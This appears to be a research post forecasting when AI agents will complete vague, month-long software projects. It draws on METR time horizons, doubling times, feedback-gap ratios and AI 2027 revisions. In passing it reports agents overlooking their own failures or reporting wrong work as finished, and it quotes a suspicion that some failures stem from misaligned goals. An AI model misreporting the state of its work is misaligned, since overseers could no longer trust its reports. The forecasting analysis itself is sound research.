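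However, the requests in BOBA come with detailed specifications, so fulfilling them requires little taste. The newer models also show no clear improvement at noticing mistakes. In *FeatureArc*, Opus 5.5 completed the most features but overlooked 95% of its earlier failures, about the same as the average for the ten agents. Luo and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 detected 50% of its wrong solutions, while a small Qwen model detected 70%. The comparison is unfair to GPT-5.5 because its mistakes were probably subtler. GPT-5.5 also repaired 75% of the errors it detected, while the Qwen model repaired 24%.

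Lifland and Greenblatt could both be right about different parts of the gap. Long projects give an agent practice at planning and repair, which the hidden-check milestone requires. They give it less practice at interpreting unclear requests or judging which of two working designs a colleague would prefer, and the vague-request milestone requires both.

### Unable, or not trying?

When an agent does poor work without outside checks, forecasters should expect the speed of improvement to depend on the cause. Developers can fix a lack of effort with better instructions, a larger budget or a small change in training, perhaps within weeks, but an inability to recognise good work might last for several generations of models.

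Some evidence suggests that agents' tests miss faults because of a lack of effort. When Egashira and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest they tried, the share of faults its test suites caught rose from 31.3% to 46.5%, and the cost per application rose from $0.45 to $2.40. That is a gain of about 6 percentage points for each doubling of cost. If the trend continued, a suite that caught 90% of the faults would cost about $290, which is little for a month-long project. The trend probably wouldn't continue that far, because the remaining faults are likely to be harder to catch.

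Other results look more like inability. The reviewers in BOBA only had to judge whether the code was right, and they still did little better than chance. Models may also fail to fix their mistakes even when the feedback is good. *Feedback Friction* (2025) gave models high-quality comments on reasoning problems over several rounds, but the models stopped improving before they reached the scores that the comments should have made possible.

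Cuadron and Gupta came closest to separating the two causes. After each failed request, they told the agent only that verification had failed and let it try one repair. This raised the average share of completed projects from 51% to 59%. A fresh start without the message didn't help, so the agents needed the information, not just another try. When they repeated the message for up to eight rounds, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired 54% to 59% of their failures. Telling the agents once which tests had failed helped about as much as three rounds of the original message.

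The agents could evidently repair many of these errors once they knew something was wrong, but it is unclear why they hadn't noticed the errors themselves. They may not have looked hard enough, or may have looked and seen nothing wrong.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving agents finished work with known errors and varying one thing at a time:

- **Budget.** If agents find steadily more errors as they get more time and money for checking, they had been making too little effort. If the number soon levels off, they can't see the rest.
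- **Hints.** Some agents would learn only that an error exists, and others would learn where it is. An agent that can't repair an error whose location it knows lacks the skill to do the work, and a better checker wouldn't help it.
- **Stated confidence.** Each agent would give a probability that the work is right before it reports. If it gives much lower probabilities to wrong work but still reports the work as finished, the fault lies in its reporting.

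For the vague-request milestone, the errors should include misunderstandings of what the client wanted as well as bugs. Greenblatt's trials suggest that these errors will have a mix of causes. He fixed many cases of skipped steps with better prompts and a better set-up. He could only partly make up for the agents' poor judgement, by having them do the projects much more thoroughly, which included a lot of low-value work. He also suspects that some apparent stupidity came from misaligned goals or from what training had rewarded.

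## Turning the evidence into months on a timeline

A forecaster can turn results like these into a date with four numbers: the time horizon that agents have now, the horizon they need, the doubling time, and a correction for missing feedback. If S is the starting horizon, T the target and d the doubling time in months, the wait before any correction is

months = d × log₂(T / S)

Here log₂(T / S) is the number of doublings between the two horizons. Going from 8 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 4.4 doublings, or 17.5 months if each doubling takes four months. The hard part is choosing numbers that refer to the same kind of task and the same success rate.

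### The starting horizon

In August 2026, METR still warned on its page of current horizons that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The main figures are that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the time horizon of the best models doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

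A working week is 40 hours, which is 1.3 doublings above the old 16-hour limit. A forecaster who had treated that limit as a measurement would have set every later date about five months too late.

The new figure roughly fits the older ones. METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours in February, and Epoch AI was already testing GPT-6 Astra in October. That is 1.7 doublings in at most eight months, or at least one every 4.6 months. This check is rough because the two readings come from different task suites and the February one was very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the February reading's 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. At four months per doubling, that interval spans almost 15 months.

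The estimated horizon also depends on choices in the analysis. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon in several ways, and the last column of this table shows each change as a delay, assuming the horizon doubles every four months.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 12 hours falls to 7 hours 11 minutes | 3 months |
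| Fit a different curve to the results | Up to 35% lower | Up to 2.5 months |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 12 hours falls to 9 hours | 1.7 months |
| Allow for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, possibly 0% to 60% | 2 months, possibly 0 to 5 |
| Treat tasks longer than 8 hours as 8-hour tasks | 10% to 15% lower | Less than 1 month |

Most of these changes lower the horizon, but their effects shouldn't be added together because they overlap. The drop from counting only private tasks came almost entirely from excluding RE-Bench, whose tasks are public. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at that kind of optimisation task.

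The least certain part is how long the tasks take people. METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas most of METR's alternatives would lower them. A systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

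The vague-request milestone also requires an 80% success rate, so the forecast must start from an 80% horizon. For Opus 4.6 this was a little over an hour, about a tenth of its 50% horizon. But much of that difference came from occasional failures on very easy tasks, which make METR's curve too shallow. When METR counted those attempts as successes, the 80% horizon rose to just over two hours and the 50% horizon fell to nine hours, about 4.5 times as long. Dividing GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon by five, which is in the middle of the range that Kwa and colleagues found, gives an 80% horizon of 8 hours. Dividing by ten would give 4 hours and make every date below one doubling time later.

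### The target and the doubling time

The target here is a project that takes one working month, which is at least a definite length. Forecasters who aim at a different milestone have chosen very different targets and revised them. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought this required from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that makes the forecast date 6.3 months earlier. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubted that any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up the companies' engineers.

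Published doubling times range from 3.6 months for recent models to 196 days (about 6.4 months) for METR's trend since 2019. In April, Kokotajlo shortened the doubling time he uses from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Going from 8 hours to a month requires 4.4 doublings, which would take 16 months at the fastest of these rates and 28 at the slowest.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, but predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. By then, reinforcement learning would make up a sizable share of the companies' spending on computing power, so they could no longer increase the amount spent on it tenfold in a year, as they could when it was a small part of the budget.

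AI could also speed up its own development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and attribute a 1.7-fold speedup to AI. If a four-month doubling time shrank by that factor, to 2.4 months, agents would reach a month-long horizon on METR's tasks in 10 months instead of 17.5. If only well-specified work sped up, the date for vaguer work would stay the same and the feedback gap would widen by more than seven months.

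The doubling time has such a large effect because every remaining doubling takes that long. In Kwa and colleagues' example, going from 39 minutes to a working month takes eight doublings. Halving the starting horizon adds a ninth doubling, while doubling the doubling time makes all eight take twice as long, which delays the forecast date eight times as much as halving the horizon does.

The doubling time matters less, relative to the starting horizon, as agents approach the target. If N doublings remain, halving the starting horizon delays the forecast date as much as lengthening the doubling time by 1/N. That was 12.5% in Kwa and colleagues' example, and it is 23% with 4.4 doublings left. How much each number matters also depends on how wrong it is likely to be. ErnestScribbler found that METR's doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which would shift the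 date here by under two months. The 2.3-fold error in the horizon would shift it by nearly five. So statistical uncertainty about the past now matters more for the starting horizon than for the doubling time. The larger uncertainty about the doubling time is whether the past rate will continue, and whether it holds at all for work without feedback.

### Three ways to correct for missing feedback

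One option is to add a fixed number of months, as *Timelines Forecast* did. Another is to divide the starting horizon by a horizon ratio. For a ratio r, agents need log₂(r) extra doublings, so the delay is

delay = d × log₂(r)

| Horizon ratio | Delay at 4 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 3 | 6.3 months | 11 months |
| 6 | 10 months | 18 months |
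| 20 | 17 months | 30 months |
| 100 | 27 months | 47 months |

The delay grows slowly with the ratio, so even a large disagreement about the ratio may change the date only moderately. Raising the ratio from 20 to 100 adds 9 months at the faster rate.

The ratio has to match the tasks used to measure the starting horizon. Greenblatt's ratio of 20 compares easy-to-check projects with METR's suite, so it applies to a forecast that starts from tasks like those in *MirrorCode*. METR's agents mostly work without a live score, so their horizons already include much of the loss from working without one. A forecast that starts from METR's suite should therefore use Greenblatt's ratio of 2 to 3 between METR's tasks and ordinary work at AI companies. The maintainers' code reviews give a similar ratio, about 3 after adjusting for their strictness and 6 before.

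Even a ratio of 6 may mean a delay of less than 10 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when tests graded its work and 8 minutes when maintainers did. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks get hardly any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, so most of the distance from 8 minutes to 50 may represent very little progress. If only the part above 30 minutes counted, the ratio would be 1.7 and the delay 3 months. The difficulty of maintainers' issues may rise differently from that of METR's tasks. Still, ratios between horizons of several hours are a safer basis for a forecast than ratios between horizons of a few minutes.

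Records from inside the AI companies suggest a much larger ratio. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how well coding agents do the company's own research work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents complete 46% of research tasks that last two to four hours without human help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, but at only 25% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. A 46% success rate on tasks of about three hours implies a 50% horizon of around 2.4 hours, one seventeenth of a working week. At four months per doubling, a ratio of 17 would mean a delay of 16 months.

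Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds even larger ratios by comparing 80% horizons. For matched models, he estimates that the horizon on METR's scale is 33 times the one inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google. The METR figures are extrapolated from other benchmarks, not measured. His numbers imply an 80% horizon at OpenAI of only about 12 minutes. With the usual slope, an agent with that horizon would complete 29% of three-hour tasks, not 46%, so success at OpenAI seems to fall unusually slowly with task length. One would expect this if agents fail many short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length, such as a lack of access or a request that nobody could fulfil. Such failures lower an 80% horizon far more than a 50% one.

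The ratio of 17 may also compare hours worked by people with different levels of familiarity with the tasks. METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on a few of METR's own issues. If OpenAI's hours are those of its own researchers, a task that takes them three hours might take a newcomer 15 to 54 hours, a range that includes GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon. This difference in familiarity could then explain the whole ratio. A forecaster can treat 17 as a pessimistic case, but a ratio of 3 seems a better central estimate.

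Both the fixed gap and the ratio assume that messy work improves as fast as tidy work. The last option instead gives messy work its own doubling time, so the delay depends on the target horizon. Suppose agents have an 80% horizon of 8 hours on METR's tasks and 2.7 hours on vague ones, and the first doubles every 4 months and the second every 8. Vague work would reach a one-month horizon 30 months after METR's tasks did, but a one-year horizon 44 months after, so a correction that works for the first target would be over a year too short for the second.

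### How far the gap moves the AI 2027 total

At Lifland's doubling time of 4.5 months, his median gap estimate of 6 months in *Timelines Forecast* corresponds to a ratio of 2.5, Jurkovic's 3 months to 1.6, and FutureSearch's 18.3 months to 17. The ratio of 2 to 3 that suits METR's suite therefore gives about the same delay as Lifland's median.

The agreement is partly accidental, because Lifland's gap starts from agents with plenty of feedback. The closer equivalent is Greenblatt's full ratio between easy-to-check projects and company work, which is 40 to 60. At Lifland's doubling time, that ratio gives 24 to 27 months, close to the 27 months Lifland would have reached without his discount for skills learned on large projects. By Greenblatt's estimate, agents could already complete about half of month-long projects that came with a good check, but were still far behind on ordinary work. That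 counts against the discount, although feedback is only one of the reasons for the difference. If feedback accounts for half of the ratio on a logarithmic scale, the gap is 12 to 13 months.

The choice of estimate for the feedback gap has a limited effect on the forecast date of a superhuman coder. Lifland's medians for the seven gaps add up to 42.5 months, Jurkovic's to 32.6 and FutureSearch's to 74.6, and the feedback gap makes up 9% to 25% of these sums. If Lifland adopted FutureSearch's estimate for feedback and kept his other numbers, his sum would rise by 12 months, or 29%. The two forecasts differ by more on the other gaps, 20 months in total.

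Adding up the table's medians by hand will usually give a date earlier than the median forecast, because each gap has a long upper tail and at least one of several gaps is fairly likely to be much longer than its median. The forecast's simulation accounts for these tails. Two independent gaps that each had Lifland's median of 6 months and his interval of 0.8 to 45 months would have a median total of about 18 months, not 12. If the gaps always ran long or short together, the median total would be exactly 12.

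Because the forecast counts months at the 2024 pace, a 1.7-fold acceleration would also let agents cross a 6-month gap in 3.5 calendar months.

### A worked forecast with two slopes

The forecast starts in November 2026 and asks when agents will reach the vague-request milestone, meaning month-long projects at an 80% success rate. It uses these inputs:

- an 80% horizon of 8 hours on METR's tasks
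- a target of 167 hours
- a doubling time of 4 months on METR's tasks
- a horizon ratio of 3 for missing feedback, so that the horizon on vague work is 2.7 hours

Going from 2.7 hours to 167 hours takes 6.0 doublings. On the "same slope" reading of the evidence, the time horizon for vague work also doubles every 4 months, so agents would need 24 months and reach the milestone in November 2028. They would have reached a month-long horizon on METR's tasks about six months earlier, in May 2028.

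On the "slower slope" reading, vague work improves at half the speed. This is the upper end of Greenblatt's guess for pretraining, on which he thinks judgement largely depends. The same six doublings then take 48 months, so agents reach the milestone in November 2030. Less extreme slopes give dates in between, such as May 2029 for a doubling time of 5 months and November 2029 for 6 months.

A larger ratio postpones both dates:

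| | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Same slope, 4 months per doubling | November 2028 | September 2029 |
| Slower slope, 8 months per doubling | November 2030 | July 2032 |

The slower slope fits badly with a ratio of 3. If tidy work doubles every 4 months and vague work every 8, the ratio itself doubles every 8 months. Projected backwards from 3, it would have been 1 in late 2025, and before that agents would have done better on vague work than on tidy work. METR's ratings had already shown the opposite in March 2025. Anyone who believes in the slower slope would therefore have to think that the two rates diverged only recently or accept a ratio well above 3. The four-point difference in messiness between the two invoice projects corresponded to a ratio of about 4.5 in early 2025. Twenty months of slower progress on vague work would have raised that to about 25, which is closer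 to what Naam reports than to Greenblatt's estimate.

### Weighing the two readings

A forecaster can use likelihood ratios to update the odds between the two readings. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is if one reading is true than if the other is. If the pieces of evidence are independent, multiplying the starting odds by the ratio for each piece gives the new odds. The ratios below are mostly judgements, and the starting odds are even.

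| Evidence | Reading it favours | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rises on METR's tidy and messy short tasks, 2023 to 2025 | Same slope | 3 |
| More freelance projects accepted by human judges, 2025 to 2026 | Same slope | 2 |
| Tests and maintainers' grades compared across five models | Slower slope | 2 |
| Slow growth of the horizon inside OpenAI, June to October 2026 | Slower slope | 2 |
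| Failures on METR's judgement tasks, November 2026 | Neither | 1 |

On METR's tasks under an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points in both the messy and tidy halves. If success on the messy half had started at 20%, progress at half the tidy speed would have brought it to about 43%, not 60%. That difference would be strong evidence for the same slope, but the samples were small and a program, rather than people, scored the results, so a ratio of 3 seems enough. For the freelance projects, a ratio of 2 allows for the extra tools, time and criticism that agents received in the later tests.

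The maintainers' grades are the only item precise enough for a calculation. Suppose the slower slope predicts that scores under the tests rise 10 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' scores, while the same slope predicts equal rises. The observed difference was 9.6 points with a standard error of 5.5. With normally distributed errors, the likelihood ratio is

exp((9.6² − (9.6 − 10)²) / (2 × 5.5²)) ≈ 4.6

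in favour of the slower slope. For models that were the best at their release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and the same formula gives 0.94, practically no evidence either way. The value of 2 is a compromise between the two.

Naam reports that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario predicted. This is direct evidence about real work, but it covers only four months. Also, tasks that agents can't do at any length would keep the 80% horizon low under either reading.

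The METR update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results suggest that judgement currently lags behind other skills, as Newsroom America reports. But both readings predict that agents in late 2026 will fail at some work of this kind, so the failures barely change the odds between them. Results will be more informative when METR gives the same tasks to later models.

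Multiplying the ratios gives 6 to 4, or a 60% chance that the slopes are the same. Adding Greenblatt's impression that judgement improves more slowly, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would return the odds to even. The pieces of evidence are not fully independent, because some of them involve the same models.

Updating from even odds to 60% in favor of equal slopes hardly changes the date. If the horizon ratio is 3 and each reading's wait has an 80% interval from 1.6 times shorter to 1.6 times longer, the median wait falls from 34 months to 31, or June 2029. Learning which reading is right would move the median much more, to 24 months if the slopes are equal or 48 if vague work improves at half speed. This may be possible fairly soon, because by November 2027 the horizon ratio should still be 3 under the first reading but about 8.5 under the second. METR's confidence intervals are often a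 factor of two in each direction, so detecting the difference reliably would require testing the same models on closely matched tasks.

### Errors that shift the date

The easiest mistake is to count the gap twice, because forecasters often build it into another number. Lifland raised the horizon he required from six months on real work to 10 years on METR's tasks, partly to allow for poor feedback. Anyone who uses that target and then divides by a ratio of 3 counts the same difficulty twice. Dividing METR's recent doubling time by 1.7 to allow for acceleration could also count some of the speed-up twice, because companies may already have used AI to build the underlying models faster.

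Mixing task classes can make a forecast too late or too early. Applying Greenblatt's ratio of 20 to a horizon from METR's suite makes the delay 17 months instead of 6.3. Starting from his one-month horizon on easy-to-check projects and leaving out the ratio would suggest that agents had reached the milestone in March 2026. Mixing success rates can also make a forecast too early. A forecaster who uses GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon at 50% for a milestone that requires 80% overstates the starting horizon by 2.3 doublings and gets a date nine months too early.

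A past lag equals a future delay only when both kinds of work improve at the same constant rate. If the horizon on tidy work is 3 times the horizon on vague work and doubles every four months, it passed today's vague-work horizon 6.3 months ago. If the vague-work horizon doubles every eight months, it will take 12.7 months to reach today's tidy-work horizon, and it will be 30 months behind by the time it reaches one month. The delay also changes when all progress speeds up. Jurkovic's 15-month lag came from a period when horizons doubled about every seven months, so it equaled 2.2 doublings. At four months per doubling, the same difference in ability is a delay of about 9 months.

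Finally, progress can seem to level off when models saturate a test. By METR's formula, a model with a 30-hour horizon should complete 76% of eight-hour tasks, and one with a 60-hour horizon 85%. METR's January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and chance can move a success rate on that many tasks by 7 points. Two models could easily get the same score even if one has twice the other's horizon. A forecaster who lengthened the doubling time because their results leveled off would be mistaking a limit of the test for a slowdown in progress.

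## Checking published forecasts against what happened

AI 2027 gives a separate number for missing feedback, and it has since revised its forecast five times and graded part of it. Nobody can score its predicted date for a superhuman coder yet, because none exists, but some of the assumptions behind that date can already be compared with events. Greenblatt's forecasts are newer, and one can be checked at the end of 2026.

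### Five revisions

| Published | Target | Lifland's median | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | December 2028 | – |
| May 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Early 2032 | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Little changed | Little changed |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

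The first two rows are outputs of the gaps model, while the later ones are overall judgements. The forecasts also have different targets. A superhuman AI researcher is roughly an AI that a company would rather use without any human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI.

In May 2025, after receiving comments on the forecast, Lifland changed the gaps model, which moved its median from December 2028 to 2030. Lifland and Jurkovic's published table of gaps still lists 6 months for feedback, so the later median apparently came from other parts of the model. Lifland's own overall median was 2030 from the start because he expected the model to have flaws he didn't know about. In August 2026, he wrote for the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027, that 2030 looked more accurate than December 2028.

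Three months later, he and his co-authors expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. An AI that replaces all the researchers would also have to do their coding, so if their latest view is right, even the model's original date may have been too late.

### A coding error worth nine months

The 2025 model assumes that AI increasingly speeds up AI research on the way to a superhuman coder. In December 2025, its authors disclosed that their code had exaggerated this speed-up, making the median forecast about nine months too early. This is the largest error they have found in the model, and it is unrelated to feedback.

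Their example starts with research going 1.1 times as fast as it would without AI and ends at 8.5 times. The model was supposed to interpolate only the part above 1, which gives a halfway speed of

1 + 0.1 × √(7.5 / 0.1) ≈ 1.87

The code left out the subtraction and addition of 1, so it calculated

1.1 × √(8.5 / 1.1) ≈ 3.06

The error also shortened the feedback gap in calendar time, although the estimate of 6 months at the 2024 pace stayed the same. If the speed-up applies only to algorithms, which Jurkovic took to be half of all AI progress, overall progress at the halfway point should have been 1.43 times as fast as in 2024. Agents would then have crossed a 6-month gap in 4.2 months, instead of the 3 months that resulted from the error.

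At the correct halfway speed, replacing Lifland's 6-month estimate of the gap with FutureSearch's 18.3 months would delay the forecast by 8.6 months. The arithmetic error therefore affected the forecast about as much as the disagreement over the size of the gap.

### Where the feedback gap went

The December 2025 model, unlike the one it replaced, does not add months for missing feedback. It originally used METR's time horizon to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. The forecasters chose the horizon they thought an Automated Coder would need, then estimated how much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) reaching it would take. Missing feedback could affect the date only through the required horizon. When Kokotajlo cut that requirement from three years to one in April 2026, he also cut whatever allowance for missing feedback it contained, without estimating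 that allowance separately.

In August the authors added two other ways to set the date. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the companies' software engineers. In a simple version, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months = d × log₂((U_target − 1) / (U_now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and 5 months for the uplift minus 1 to double. Reaching an Automated Coder would then take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. The result depends heavily on the current uplift, which is hard to measure. If it is 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's employees, reaching an Automated Coder takes 13 months. If it is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound after a METR study, it takes 44 months.

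Uplift has one advantage over the time horizon for this question, because engineers' real work includes vague requests and results that are hard to check, and any trouble agents have with these lowers the uplift. But a high uplift doesn't show that agents can do that work. If agents did 95% of the coding instantly and people had to do the remaining 5%, engineers would be 20 times as productive. That would meet Kokotajlo's threshold even though the company still needed its engineers. A reader commenting on the August update made much the same objection, asking for evidence that the AI can work independently of human coders.

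The full model allows for this with a parameter for how coding tasks are spread in difficulty, including whether there is a long tail that agents master only much later. Vague, hard-to-check work could be in that tail. But the estimate of the tail's length comes from how fast uplift is rising, not from data on feedback, so a task that agents have not begun to speed up has almost no influence on it.

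The rest of the difficulty falls under research taste, a separate part of the model that covers skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI gains this skill after seeing early results from an evaluation by P-Zero Research. Halstead, a co-author, reports that Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in it. But the evaluation's tasks are verifiable, so the results are weaker evidence about projects like the two unpublished research questions, where Claude Opus 4.8 abandoned reasonable ideas after small experiments.

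All three methods gave similar dates in August, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift inputs. None of the methods tests whether the allowance for missing feedback is right.

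### Grading the predictions for 2025

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what happened. In February they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, more data had raised their estimate to about 75%, and the August update gave a range of 70% to 90%.

Stretching the scenario's timeline to match a slower pace converts that pace into a date. AI 2027 was published a quarter of the way through 2025, and its scenario reaches full coding automation 1.75 years later. At 75% of that pace, it would take 2.33 years, until mid-2027. The August range gives dates from about March to October 2027.

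Stretching the scenario this way assumes that progress will continue at the same fraction of the predicted pace, including progress on the feedback gap. Agents reach that gap late in the model. The graded predictions concern earlier stages, so scoring well on them can't confirm the model's assumptions about later stages.

The individual grades are more informative than the average. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, because that curve contained an error. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software issues with tests, AI 2027 predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted.

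Uplift was also behind the forecast, even though the time horizon was on pace. An underestimated feedback gap would produce this pattern, because agents would improve on METR's tasks while engineers gained less than expected. Lifland and Kokotajlo give a simpler explanation, which is that they had overestimated uplift in early 2025. Their estimates for the end of that year were about what they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. The overestimate could still reflect agents' trouble with vague work, but it was a mistake about how useful agents already were, not necessarily about how fast they would improve.

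OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Customers evidently found agents useful on their own work, though they may have bought them mostly for jobs where people check the output.

### Why a wider gap shortened Greenblatt's timeline

In April 2026, Greenblatt raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. This change implies that he considered the new evidence a little over twice as likely if automation comes by then as if it doesn't. Much of that evidence was AI systems' success on easy-to-check software projects, which had also led him to raise his estimate of the ratio of their time horizon on such projects to their horizon on METR's suite from 4 to 20.

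The two changes are compatible because the ratio grew through gains on easy-to-check work. Agents had become much better at that work than he expected, and no worse at anything else. He saw no sign that the ratio of 2 to 3 between METR's suite and ordinary company work was growing quickly.

In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt gives several reasons for treating the success as a sign of faster progress overall. The projects looked hard, so completing them suggested that the models were generally more capable. He also saw the horizon on such work growing faster than exponentially, earlier than he had expected, which makes similar growth elsewhere more believable. Simple changes to how people set up agents also brought large gains, so existing models could probably do more than most users saw.

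He also expects some direct help with AI research. Agents with a good way to check their work can write a fast version of an experiment from an exact specification, build internal tools, or test prompts against a cheap benchmark. But he thinks only a small share of the work at AI companies is like this. Most machine-learning research needs expensive experiments, or judgement to choose and interpret them. If agents excelled only at easy-to-check work, he would expect a moderate speed-up until the companies hit another bottleneck.

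These views are in some tension with his probability. He thinks that at the current rate, AI is at least several years from using expensive resources as well as the best human researchers do, and fewer than three years remained until the end of 2028. His 30% therefore depends on progress speeding up, or on companies finding a way to automate research without that much taste. He considers the second route plausible up to a point, because fast engineers would speed up research a lot even with mediocre taste, but they would still need people to supply ideas.

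One event can't show whether 30% was a good probability. The same forecaster also wrote, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, that Anthropic's prediction was unlikely to come true. That view can be checked sooner, but Anthropic's prediction is also still open, and its failure wouldn't show whether missing feedback was the reason.

### The prediction for the end of 2026

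Greenblatt's most specific prediction was that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on easy-to-check software tasks that need few new ideas. Nobody has published a measurement that settles it.

GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon on METR's suite was about 40 hours in November. Greenblatt's ratio of 20 would put its horizon on easy-to-check tasks at 800 hours, or just under five working months. A horizon of two working years would need a ratio of 100, and ten years would need 500. By this rough estimate, the prediction holds only if the ratio has grown at least several-fold since March. Greenblatt already thought a ratio well above 100 was plausible and expected unusually fast growth on these tasks.

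The prediction also overlaps with his starting estimate in March, which put the horizon between one month and several years. If the top of that range was right, the lower part of the prediction had already come true. A ten-year horizon would be clear evidence of rapid growth, but a two-year horizon might only show that the March estimate was cautious.

*MirrorCode* isn't enough to settle the question, because its best-documented rebuild was only weeks of human work and the human times for larger programs are rough estimates. A fair test would give an agent projects that take people years, each with a budget comparable to human wages, and count how many it finishes when the tests aren't used to choose among its attempts. It would also need a rule for projects that a large team could divide into week-long pieces.

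### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The strongest recent evidence for short timelines comes from inside Anthropic, where METR staff spent 11 weeks in 2026 reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

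METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies on an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the increase in pace at 1.9-fold, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

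METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the overall acceleration is 1.9-fold, AI's share gives a speed-up of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72, close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. The lower figure of 1.4 gives only 1.32. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive, Lifland and colleagues' model had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. They calculate that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

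*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so we can infer little from it about more complex real-world work. The index could rise twice as fast even if agents did not improve at handling vague requests. Faster research also doesn't show that agents are doing the vague parts of it. If half of the researchers' work were easy to check and agents did that half instantly, the researchers could work twice as fast while still doing the other half themselves.

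A general speed-up would shorten the feedback gap in calendar time. METR found no obvious bottleneck, such as vaguely defined work, that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

The November forecasts go further than METR's evidence. Extending the recent trend in research taste in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Extending employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Among runs of the full model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027, but it was later among runs that also matched a smaller speed-up in May. All of these forecasts assume that the remaining research skills will keep improving as models do, including those that can't be checked quickly.

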